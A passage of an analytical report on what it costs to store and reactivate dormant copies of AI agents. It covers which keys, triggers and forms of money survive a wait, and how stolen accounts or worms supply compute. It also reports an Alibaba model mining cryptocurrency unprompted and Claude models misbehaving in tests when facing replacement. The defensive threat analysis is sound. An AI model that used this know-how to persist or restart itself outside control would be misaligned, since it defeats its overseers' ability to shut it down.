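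The running cost depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose each step reads a 50,000-token history and 2,000 tokens of new input, and writes 1,000 tokens of output. If the history is in the provider's cache, the step costs 3.6 cents. The history accounts for 1.5 cents of this, the new input for 0.6 cents and the output for 1.5 cents. An agent that took one step a minute would cost $2.16 an hour, or about $1,580 a month.

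An agent that takes 20 steps a day is much cheaper to run, even if its history has dropped out of the cache each time. Each step then costs about 17 cents, and the monthly total is around $104. The agent costs nothing between steps, whereas the holder of an own-weights agent has to keep paying rent while it waits for an email, or shut the model down and reload it later. Moonshot also sells monthly subscriptions from $19 to $199, which include limited use of its own agents.

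### Reactivation is cheap and running is not

The next table separates the cost of reactivation, which the holder pays once, from the running cost. All three agents use their hardware or provider 24 hours a day.

| Reference case | One-off cost of reactivation | Running cost per hour | Running cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large own-weights agent, 16 H200s | about $180 | $73.76 | about $54,000 |
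| Small own-weights agent, one A100 | about $1.30 | $1.94 | about $1,400 |
| Hosted-model agent, one step a minute | about 5 cents | $2.16 | about $1,580 |

The agents in the first and last rows use the same model at almost the same pace, since a step on the 16 H200s also takes about a minute. The own-weights agent still costs 34 times as much to run, because a provider shares its hardware among many customers. An accelerator that has read a weight from memory can use it for many requests before reading the next, so each extra request costs little.

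A short formula shows the effect. If the hardware costs *p* dollars an hour and produces *s* tokens a second, then

Price per million tokens = 1,000,000 × *p* / (3,600 × *s*)

For one request on the 16 H200s, *p* is $73.76 and *s* is 16.8, which gives about $1,220 per million tokens. With 54 requests at once, *s* rises to about 147 and the price falls to about $140. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens and presumably covers its costs with larger, busier and better-tuned systems. Its hosted version is also faster, at 62 tokens a second according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At that rate, an hour of continuous output costs $3.35, plus the charge for input.

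The small model isn't cheap per token either. Running one agent alone on an A100, at $1.94 an hour and 37 tokens a second, costs at least $14.50 per million tokens. That is close to Moonshot's price for a model with 100 times as many parameters, so anyone who wants only the output has a strong reason to buy it from a provider. Holding the weights makes sense for people who can't or won't depend on a provider, or who have a retrained or stolen model that no provider sells.

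### Saving memory with smaller number formats

A model stored with fewer bits per weight needs fewer chips. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB and need about 24 B300s, which would cost $224 an hour in total. The released files use four-bit weights and need eight B300s. Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights late in its development, so these files are the standard version of Kimi K3, and someone who runs them loses no performance compared with the model that Moonshot tested.

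Further compression could halve the cost again. At about 2.7 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fit on eight H200s with some working memory to spare, and the rent would fall to $37 an hour. But quality usually drops quickly below four bits, and models often make noticeably more mistakes at two or three. For most models, going from 16 bits to eight makes little measurable difference, and going to four reduces accuracy slightly if the developer didn't train for it.

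Small losses in accuracy matter more to an agent than to a chatbot because an agent's steps build on one another. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from an error would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step task. If compression lowers the rate per step to 98 per cent, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the actual drop would be smaller.

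Compression helps the small case more. The 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The card rents for a median of $0.48 an hour, or about $350 a month, which is a quarter of the A100's price. The compressed model may also run faster because the card reads less data for each token. The 4090's memory delivers about one terabyte per second, which allows up to 60 tokens a second. Many people already own such a card and would pay only for electricity.

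### Saving money with slower hardware

An agent that can wait for answers can pay less for them. Doubleword, a company that sells access to hosted models, charges the same as Moonshot for immediate answers from Kimi K3, but half as much, $7.50 per million output tokens, for answers that may take up to 24 hours. The delay suits large batches of separate questions better than it suits an agent, because each of an agent's steps depends on the result of the last, and a task of 50 steps could take 50 days.

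Own-weights agents can also run without a rack of accelerators. One user on Moonshot's page wondered about running Kimi K3 on a workstation with a terabyte of ordinary memory and two consumer graphics cards. The model would have to shrink to less than three bits per weight to fit. The processor would then read about 37 GB per token, and if the memory delivered 400 GB per second, the model could produce at most ten or eleven tokens a second. That ceiling isn't far below the 16.8 tokens a second measured on the H200s, but a real workstation would be slower.

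If the computer has even less memory, it has to read weights from its solid-state drive as it needs them, and a 1,000-token step takes about two hours. The holder would pay for little more than a desktop computer and electricity, but the agent could take only a dozen steps a day. It could answer an occasional email, but it could not break into a network faster than defenders responded.

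## Accounts, credentials and money needed to run again

Companies that rent chips or sell model output require a working account. To turn a stored archive into a running agent, the holder needs access to the storage account, the decryption key if the files are encrypted, an account with a compute or model provider, and a way to pay. Something also has to start the process. All of these must work at the same time, so a copy stored for years may be unusable even though its files are intact. Someone who keeps the small reference model on a disk at home and owns a suitable gaming card needs only the files, any decryption key, and something to start the process.

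### Something has to stay awake

A dormant copy can be restarted by a timer or another agent that has kept running throughout the wait, or by a person who remembers the copy and still wants it back.

Timers are the cheapest trigger. Amazon charges about $1 per million runs of a scheduled job, after a free monthly allowance, so checking once a day whether to wake an agent would cost far less than a cent a year. But a timer can only apply a rule that somebody set in advance, such as a date. An agent that judges whether the moment is right costs more. If a hosted-model agent on Kimi K3 read 50 KB of files once a day and wrote a short answer, each check would cost about 4 cents. That adds up to $14 a year, a little less than Amazon charges to archive Kimi K3's weights.

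Triggers also stop working over time. A scheduled job stops when the account it belongs to closes. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, switches off scheduled jobs in public projects after 60 days without activity. A person who was meant to restart the agent may lose interest or no longer have the phone that receives the sign-in codes. American phone companies can give a disconnected number to a new customer after 45 days.

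Defenders can look for the trigger even when they can't read the archive. A timer that starts an agent needs the keys for retrieving the files and renting the hardware, so a copy of those keys must exist outside the encrypted archive. The timer also appears in the account's list of scheduled tasks. Looking for a timer doesn't help if a person or an organisation restarts the agent for its own reasons, as in the OpenAI case, where the company started the later run itself.

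### Credentials that expire without anyone acting

Programs identify themselves to online services with keys or tokens, which work much like passwords. Many services issue both an access token, which the program presents with each request, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

Access tokens rarely last overnight. The British Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps Microsoft's default of one hour because the ministry could not cut off a thief before a stolen token expired, so a longer lifetime would give the thief more time. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* lists lifetimes from a few minutes to several hours.

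Refresh tokens last longer, but some depend on regular use. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, the default lifetime is 90 days for most applications, and each use produces a new one. An agent that runs every week can keep its access for years, while one that stays dormant for 91 days needs somebody to sign in again. Google's limit for unused tokens has been six months, according to documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*. Google also ends refresh tokens after seven days for most applications still in testing, and lets companies require staff to sign in to its cloud again after 1 to 24 hours. Providers set these limits themselves, since OAuth 2.0, the standard behind such tokens, has no rule on whether refresh tokens expire, according to IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025).

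Web certificates share a maximum lifetime, which is getting shorter. A certificate lets a browser or another program check that a server belongs to the domain name it uses. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the companies that issue certificates and the makers of the main browsers agreed to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. According to DigiCert's *Moving to 199-day validity for public TLS certificates* (2025), it falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Some issuers are ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt issues 90-day certificates by default, offers six-day ones as an option, and plans a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

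The forum's main argument for shorter lifetimes also applies to other credentials. A certificate records what was true when it was issued, and becomes less reliable as domains change hands and keys leak. The issuer can revoke a bad certificate early, but somebody has to notice the problem, the issuer has to act, and browsers have to receive the update. Expiry requires none of these steps, because every browser can check the certificate's end date against the clock.

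An expired certificate is a small obstacle for a dormant agent, though. An agent needs a certificate only if it runs a server that others connect to, and it can usually get a replacement within minutes if it still controls the domain name. The same ballot makes that control more important, because issuers can now reuse an old check that a customer controls a domain, but by 2029 they won't be able to reuse one that is more than 10 days old. The domain registration usually needs renewing every year or every few years, and once it lapses, somebody else can buy the name.

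| Credential | Lifetime | After a year's dormancy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon temporary credentials | minutes to several hours | expired |
| Microsoft access token | 1 hour by default | expired |
| Microsoft refresh token | 90 days by default, renewed by use | expired |
| Google refresh token | may lapse after 6 months without use | probably expired |
| Public web certificate issued now | at most 200 days | expired |
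| Amazon long-term access key | no limit | works unless somebody has revoked it |

### Keys that keep working for years

Amazon's long-term access keys never expire. AWS recommends temporary credentials instead, and the CIS benchmark, a widely used security checklist, calls for replacing long-term keys every 90 days, but many companies don't. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. Among their Amazon users with active keys, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2026. For Google's service accounts, which belong to programs, the share rose from about 17 to 29 per cent. On Microsoft's cloud it fell from a peak of about 17 per cent in 2024 to about 13 per cent.

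Keys often keep working even after they have been made public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers keys, passwords and other secrets that developers accidentally published on GitHub. In January 2026 the company retested secrets that had worked when it found them in earlier years. About 64 per cent of those found in 2022 still worked, as did 66 per cent of those from 2023, 70 per cent from 2024 and 77 per cent from 2025.

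These figures suggest that owners who replace a leaked key mostly do so early. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working by the time of the test. The 2022 secrets had had three more years to fail, but the share still working was only 13 percentage points lower. When GitGuardian tested the 2022 group a year earlier, nearly 70 per cent still worked, and about one in twelve of those stopped working during 2025. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the keys that still worked in January 2026 to stop working.

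GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and it could test only secrets that a program can check automatically. The numbers may also understate how long an unleaked key lasts, because the owner of a published key has more reason to replace it. How long a dormant agent's keys last may depend on who created them. If the agent's holder created a key for the agent to use, there may be no one else who would revoke it. A company that discovers an agent has copied its keys should replace them the same day.

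Under Microsoft's rules, when a user changes their password, the refresh tokens obtained with the old password stop working. Tokens obtained by other sign-in methods keep working, as do those issued to applications that run on a server. An administrator can end every kind by revoking all of the user's refresh tokens.

An agent's chance of running again depends heavily on how many keys it needs and how many spares it has. Suppose each key has a 64 per cent chance of working after four years, and the keys fail independently. If the agent needs three different keys, say for storage, compute and email, the chance that all of them work is 26 per cent. If it needs only one of three keys, the chance that at least one works is 95 per cent. Defenders who find one key in an agent's files therefore need to look for the others before assuming they have locked it out.

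### New accounts start with no accelerators

If the old account is gone, the holder can open another, but large clouds don't let new customers rent a rack of accelerators straight away. Amazon sets its limits in vCPUs, units of ordinary processing power that come with every rented machine. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default limit of zero vCPUs for each GPU family and five for standard machines. Two Amazon machines with eight H200s each, enough to run Kimi K3, have 384 vCPUs in total, so the customer has to request an increase and wait for Amazon's decision.

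The wait for a higher GPU limit varies. TU Delft ICT Innovation, which supports researchers at a Dutch university, also shows a zero limit for one of Amazon's GPU families and reports that increases usually take less than a working day. A customer on Amazon's support forum wrote in *How can I get GPU quota* that requests take days and are often refused.

Microsoft similarly sets separate default limits for specialised GPU machines, according to its *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. According to a reply to Pranav's *I need to create NC24ads A100 series GPU but when* (2024), a question on Microsoft's support forum, the default is zero and a Microsoft team reviews each request for more.

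Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes a limit on the total number of GPUs a new account can use worldwide, in addition to limits for each region and chip. It gives no default figure. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a paying customer who wanted one small GPU reported that the worldwide limit was zero and that Google's system had rejected a request to raise it. Google Cloud says customers on a free trial can't add GPUs or request a higher limit. For Nvidia's H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 chips, Google lists quotas only for long commitments and for spare capacity that it can take back, not for ordinary on-demand use.

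Google says its quotas protect other customers from unexpected surges in demand. They also mean that a new account needs the provider's approval before it can rent the hardware for the large case. They restrict a hosted-model agent much less, because its harness runs comfortably on five vCPUs. Providers raise limits for customers with a record of use, so an established account with an approved GPU limit is worth more than a new one, both to a holder who has kept it and to a thief. The limits apply only to customers of the clouds that set them, and other companies that rent out GPUs have their own rules.

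### Which money survives the wait

Reactivating the agent in the large case costs about $180, but running it for a month costs about $54,000. The money for either has to remain available until the agent is reactivated.

A payment card doesn't tie up money in advance, and when it expires, card networks can automatically send the new details to some merchants. But the bank can block the card or close the account. Prepaid credit with a model provider doesn't depend on a working card, but it often expires. Under terms published by 2025, credit bought from OpenAI or Anthropic expires after a year. The credit also becomes unusable if the provider suspends the account.

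Cryptocurrency doesn't expire. Whoever has the private key, a short string of characters that fits easily in an agent's state, can spend the balance years later. But the balance may be worth much less by then. Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its dollar value between November 2021 and November 2022. After a fall of that size, money set aside to run the large case for one month would cover about a week. Bitcoin has risen steeply in other years, so the balance could also grow while the agent is dormant.

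Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep each coin worth one dollar, usually by holding reserves. They mostly avoid large price swings, but USDC, one of the biggest, fell briefly to about 88 cents in March 2023 when one of its issuer's banks failed. The issuers of USDC and its larger rival USDT can freeze coins at a particular address, and have done so at the request of police and courts. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, but an exchange can block a customer's account.

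| Form of money | Lapses with time? | Can lose value? | Who can freeze it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | yes, usually in 3 to 5 years | depends on the bank balance or credit limit | the bank |
| Prepaid credit | often after a year | buys less if prices rise | the provider |
| Bitcoin held directly | no | yes, by a large amount | nobody directly |
| Stablecoin held directly | no | rarely, but it has happened | the issuer |

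Large cloud providers normally bill a card or a bank account, so someone with only cryptocurrency usually has to convert it through an exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities.

### Agents with funds of their own

Agents can already make payments when people let them. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service with stablecoins, one request at a time. An agent using it needs a funded wallet but no card or subscription.

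There is less evidence of agents earning money. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost money. An AI chatbot called Truth Terminal did better, but through publicity rather than work, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its followers later sent it tokens that were for a time worth far more.

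The closest case to an agent raising funds unprompted comes from Alibaba, where researchers reported that ROME, a model they were training, had used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The agent was running on hardware the company had already paid for, and the company's security systems detected the activity. No agent in these cases set money aside and later used it to pay for running it again. Even with a funded wallet, a dormant agent would need something to trigger the spending.

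### Stolen accounts and stolen hardware

A thief who takes over a cloud account gets the victim's credentials, payment method and GPU limit together. The victim pays the bill, and the thief can use the account only until somebody notices.

Stolen keys for AI services are especially useful to agents that run on hosted models, because one key can be all the harness needs to buy output. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for such services in 2025, 81 per cent more than the year before. Datadog reports that criminals also resell access to stolen AI accounts. In its data, nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini through the cloud rely on long-lived keys, and 97 per cent of those that use Microsoft's AI service leave its default keys available.

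In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that a thief using a stolen account to run hosted models could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day, and it later raised the figure to more than $100,000 for more expensive models. These worst-case estimates assume the thief uses as much as the provider allows one account, so a typical loss is probably much smaller.

Across intrusions of all kinds, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Two weeks is 336 hours, and at the median November 2026 rents the three reference cases would cost the victim these amounts:

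| Reference case | Bill after 14 days |
|---|---|
| Large own-weights agent, 16 H200s | about $24,800 |
| Small own-weights agent, one A100 | about $650 |
| Hosted-model agent, one step a minute | about $730 |

A company that rarely rents GPUs would probably notice the first bill well before the two weeks ended. AWS's *Manage IAM access keys securely* tells customers who suspect a theft to look for unexpected costs and for machines they didn't start. Amazon also has a quarantine policy that restricts what a compromised key can do. A company with a large cloud bill is less likely to catch the two smaller agents through spending alerts, so it also needs to check which accounts are using GPUs or models and why.

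The median also gives a rough idea of how long stolen compute lasts. If defenders were equally likely to discover an ongoing intrusion on any day, and half of intrusions lasted at least 14 days, then 23 per cent would last at least 30 days and about 1 per cent at least 90. To run for a year, an agent would have to move many times, and each move would need another account, another approved GPU limit and, for the large case, another copy of the weights.

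Some intruders last much longer than this calculation implies. Mandiant attributes the longer median partly to attackers who establish themselves in edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the outside, where monitoring is often poor. These devices could hold an agent's state or a timer, but they rarely have enough memory to run even the small reference model, so the model would usually have to run somewhere else.

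A thief can also do without cloud accounts by using victims' computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a prototype worm that spread through an isolated test network using an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. The model ran on machines the worm had already taken over, so each further machine cost the attacker nothing. The worm didn't buy service from an AI company, so no AI company could stop it by refusing service.

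The prototype reached half the network in about five days, which is well under Mandiant's 14-day median. It spread much more slowly than older worms because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. But Guan and colleagues built the test network without internal barriers, which they call a worst case. The worm also did not hide its activity, and it left consistent traces that ordinary network monitoring could detect, although the researchers warn that a real attacker might try to avoid leaving them.

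## How the two costs compare and how waiting changes them

For a holder who pays for the hardware instead of stealing it, running an agent for a month costs tens of thousands of times as much as storing it for a month. Kimi K3 costs about $54,000 a month to run and $1.55 to store, a ratio of about 35,000. The ratio is similar for a model one-thirtieth the size. The ratio grew in 2026 because accelerator rents rose while Amazon's archive price stayed the same.

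### Deriving the ratio

Suppose a model's weights take up *W* gigabytes and an archive charges *s* dollars per GB-month. To run the model, the holder has to rent *k* gigabytes of accelerator memory for each gigabyte of weights, where *k* is greater than 1. If each accelerator has *M* gigabytes, the holder needs *kW*/*M* of them. Each costs *P* dollars an hour, and an average month has 730 hours.

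Monthly storage cost = *W* × *s*

Monthly running cost = 730 × *P* × *k* × *W* / *M*

Dividing the second by the first removes *W*:

*R* = 730 × *P* × *k* / (*M* × *s*)

Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 GB, so *k* is about 1.45. The table uses the November 2026 median rents and Amazon's archive rate of $0.00099.

| Model and hardware | *P* | *M* | *k* | *R* |
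|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s | $4.61 | 141 GB | 1.45 | about 35,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s | $9.32 | 288 GB | 1.48 | about 35,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 | $1.94 | 80 GB | 1.48 | about 26,000 |
| Compressed Qwen3.6-27B on one RTX 4090 | $0.48 | 24 GB | 1.43 | about 21,000 |

Lower GPU rental prices reduce the ratio, but it stays in the tens of thousands. It would be about 30,000 with H200s at $4 an hour and about 20,000 with an A100 at $1.50 an hour.

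The ratio of running cost to storage cost doesn't depend on model size, because a model twice as large needs twice the archive space and twice the accelerator memory. It depends mostly on the price of a gigabyte in each place. A gigabyte of H200 memory rents for about $24 a month, while a gigabyte in the archive costs a tenth of a cent. *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* (Rojas, 2026) describes archive pricing as a bet that customers will never open most of what they store. Providers can't make that bet on a running model, because the chips reread its weights for every token.

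Model size still affects the ratio a little, because cards at these prices are rented whole. A 4 GB model on a 24 GB card has a *k* of 6 and a ratio of about 88,000. Very large models also need data-centre chips with fast links between them, and these cost more per gigabyte than gaming cards.

The class of storage makes a bigger difference. Amazon's ordinary storage costs 23 times as much as its deepest archive, so using ordinary storage lowers the ratio of running cost to storage cost for Kimi K3 to about 1,500. The formula doesn't cover hosted-model agents, which share accelerators with a provider's other customers. For a hosted-model agent with 4 MB of state that takes one step a minute, running costs about 400 million times as much as storage.

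### Where price stops being an obstacle

Keeping Kimi K3 in the archive for a month costs as much as running it for 75 seconds, so an hour of running costs as much as 48 months of storage. For the small model on an A100, a month of storage costs as much as 99 seconds of running. Just loading Kimi K3 and starting the server takes 13 minutes, and the rent for that time would pay for ten months of storage.

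Getting the files out is also expensive relative to storing them. Rojas warns that retrieval can cost as much as 20 months of storage, which matches Amazon's standard retrieval fee of $0.02 per GB. The egress fee of $0.09 per GB adds the equivalent of another 91 months. Moving a large archive out of Amazon therefore costs about as much as keeping it there for nine years.

These sums are small in dollars, though. Reactivating Kimi K3 costs about $180, and running it for two hours afterwards brings the total to about $330. At the speed measured on the H200s, the agent could take about 120 steps of 1,000 tokens in those two hours, which may be enough to log in with a stored password and send a batch of messages. Almost anyone who wants a single short reactivation can afford one, and price alone prevents only sustained running.

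Running the small model continuously costs $1,400 a month, which is too little to stop a holder from doing it. Price also does little to stop a holder who runs an agent only for short periods. Keeping Kimi K3 in ordinary storage near the accelerators and running it for two hours once a month would cost about $2,400 a year, including the start-up time and the storage. Running it continuously would cost almost $650,000 a year.

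### What has happened to the three prices

AWS now lists its deepest archive at $0.00099 per GB-month, the same price given in the 2019 launch announcement, StorageNewsletter's *AWS S3 Glacier Deep Archive Storage Class for Secure, Durable Object Storage*.

That may not last. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that NetApp, which sells storage systems to companies, raised the prices of its hard-drive products by up to 40 per cent on 31 October 2026 and those of some storage subscriptions by up to 35 per cent two weeks later. If Amazon raised its archive rate by 40 per cent, storing Kimi K3 would cost $26 a year and the ratio would fall to about 25,000.

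Accelerator rents rose in 2026. One-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop once Nvidia's next generation of chips arrived (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). Coding agents and other new uses increased demand, and expensive memory chips delayed new machines. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

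Amazon also raised its price for reserved blocks of GPU time by about 20 per cent starting in July, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026). The company cited supply and demand, and left its other computing prices unchanged.

Posted on-demand prices understate a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change them, so customers find the machines sold out before they see a higher price. Sarı's index of posted rates still shows a rise for newer chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that increase probably came from more powerful chips joining the listings. The median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

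The third price, what a customer pays for a given level of AI performance, has fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

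The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it falls at 32 per cent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium at first, which competition then removes.

These figures may not apply well to agents. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the longer report behind the article, uses benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. None of them tests the long, open-ended jobs that people give to agents. A reader commenting on the article expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because that price includes failed attempts and human checking.

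### How rents can rise while AI gets cheaper

The two trends are compatible because rent is only one part of what a task costs:

Cost of a task = rent per GPU-hour × GPU-hours the task takes

If GPU rents rise by 40 per cent while the cost of a task falls 13-fold, and providers' profit margins stay the same, the task must take about one-eighteenth as many GPU-hours. Newer models need fewer GPU-hours for the same result because developers can now get equal performance from smaller models and the software that runs them makes better use of each chip.

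Providers' margins change, so some of the fall in prices doesn't come from better technology. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can sell, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. They had too little data on software engineering, the benchmark closest to an agent's work, to rule out the possibility of no progress.

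Most of that factor of three doesn't apply to frozen weights. Kimi K3 will have 2.8 trillion parameters and need 1.56 TB of fast memory however long it stays in an archive. Better software and newer chips could produce more tokens per hour, so a task might finish sooner. But the holder would still have to rent enough accelerators to fit all the weights in memory, and the hourly bill would depend on rental prices.

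A hosted-model agent benefits fully from falling prices because its holder can give the saved state to whichever model is cheapest at the time. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an agent that costs $1,580 a month today would cost about $9 a month in two years for the same quality of output. At the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older levels of performance, it would cost about $72 a month. The holder of an unmodified open-weight model can also switch to a cheaper model, but someone who wants a particular set of weights, such as a stolen or retrained model, cannot.

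Holders who insist on an old hosted model may even pay more. Gundlach and colleagues saw prices rise for some older models, generally because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them, and excluded these cases from their estimates.

### How a stored copy loses value

While the stored files stay the same, better models become available to everyone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. If a thief steals a leading model the size of Kimi K3 and stores it for a year, a free model that scores about as well may by then run on a gaming card that rents for $350 a month. The stolen model would still need $54,000 worth of accelerators.

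Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses the same trend to argue that open models threaten the leading AI companies less than people think, because newer models are better and are cheaper to run at any given level of capability. The argument is stronger for a stored copy, because the gap between it and newer models widens every month it stays in storage.

A stored model loses value to a criminal who can get something better for less, but it can still do the same harm to a target that hasn't changed. If a company never updates its servers, a model that could break into them in 2026 could still do so in 2029.

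When targets do change, the agent's saved state becomes less useful. Notes about a flaw in a server are worthless once the owner fixes it, and a list of employees to impersonate goes out of date as people leave. Saved passwords and keys may also have expired.

Changes to outside services can stop the agent from running at all. A hosted-model agent usually requests a particular model by name, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, was retired exactly a year after that date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months, and Anthropic guarantees its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, only until 9 November 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, but sends it to customers who are using the model, so an agent that has been dormant for a year would not receive it.

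If the provider has retired the agent's model, a person can replace the model's name in a minute. A timer set to restart the agent can't do this unless the harness already includes a way to choose a new model. Own-weights agents don't have this problem, because no provider can retire files on somebody else's disk. But whoever holds the files may have to find old versions of the software that runs the model, or adapt the files to newer versions.

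### Waiting as an option

A dormant copy of an agent works much like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to do something later, such as buy a share at an agreed price. The copy's holder pays a small storage fee and can decide later whether to run the agent. If running it would lose money, the holder leaves the files alone and loses only the fee.

Let *V* be what a job is worth to the holder today and *a* the fraction of that value lost each year. Let *C* be the cost of running the agent for the job today, *b* the fraction by which that cost falls each year, and *h* the yearly storage bill. Leaving out interest, the gain from running the agent after *t* years is

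Gain = *V*(1 − *a*)^*t* − *C*(1 − *b*)^*t* − *ht*

Waiting one year before running the agent is better than running it now if the saving exceeds the loss:

*bC* > *aV* + *h*

For Kimi K3, *h* is $18.50 and makes no practical difference. If the job is already worth more than it costs, waiting can pay only when the running cost falls by a larger percentage each year than the value does.

The table shows the gain in dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred, from an example job that needs a month of continuous running and is worth $80,000 today. Running the large own-weights agent for that month would cost $54,000, and running the hosted-model agent would cost $1,580. The table leaves out storage and the one-off cost of reactivation, which are too small to affect the comparison.

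| Years waited | Own weights: rent flat, value halves yearly | Own weights: rent falls 20% a year, value halves | Own weights: rent falls 20% a year, value falls 10% | Hosted model: price falls 13-fold a year, value falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 | 78,400 |
| 1 | −14,000 | −3,200 | 28,800 | 71,900 |
| 2 | −34,000 | −14,600 | 30,200 | 64,800 |
| 3 | −44,000 | −17,600 | 30,700 | 58,300 |
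| 4 | −49,000 | −17,100 | 30,400 | 52,500 |

If the value halves each year, the holder does best to run the agent at once. After a year the job would lose money, even if rents fell by 20 per cent. Rents for the pre-2020 chips in Sarı's index fell about that fast, and the H200's rent may fall similarly as it ages. But the market expected falling rents before 2026 too.

Waiting pays only in the case where the value falls by 10 per cent a year and rents fall by 20 per cent. The holder then does best by waiting three years, which gains $4,700 more than running the agent now. A job could lose value this slowly if newer models didn't make it easier for anyone else to do, but such jobs are probably rare.

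Even this advantage depends on the copy surviving. If the archive has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each year, the expected gain after one year is $25,900, slightly less than the $26,000 available immediately, and it continues to fall after that.

The hosted-model agent has little reason to wait either, although its running cost falls fastest. That cost is so small compared with the value of the job that saving nearly all of it doesn't make up for losing 10 per cent of the job's value.

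*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and fellow astronomers at the University of Arizona, gives a related rule for when to delay a long computation and buy a faster computer later. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. A job that would take *N* months today then finishes after *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months if the researcher waits *s* months before starting. Waiting gets the job done sooner only if it would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months today. For a 41-month job, waiting a year saves about three months overall.

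The threshold is shorter when prices fall faster. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would be 12/ln 13, or 4.7 months. At the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, it would be about 11 months. A hosted-model agent with a task of a few weeks would therefore finish sooner by starting now. An agent running frozen weights on chips whose price and speed don't change has no threshold, because waiting never makes it finish sooner.

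These calculations assume that prices and values change smoothly, but a holder may be waiting for a single event, such as free access to a rack of accelerators or the discovery of a flaw that the agent could exploit. Storage is so cheap that even a remote chance of such an event can justify keeping the agent. If the event would be worth $5,000 after running costs, paying $18.50 a year for storage makes sense when the yearly chance of the event is better than about one in 270. Holders may therefore keep many copies that they never run.

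### Anthropic's archive of retired models

AI companies face the same gap between storage and running costs when they retire a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement.

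Anthropic called the promise "a small and low-cost first step". Keeping old models available to customers is harder, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs its own weights in accelerator memory, even if few people use it. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but ten models as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $185 a year to store at Amazon's archive rate. Running one copy of each, with eight B300s per model, would cost about $3.5 million a year at the median reserved price.

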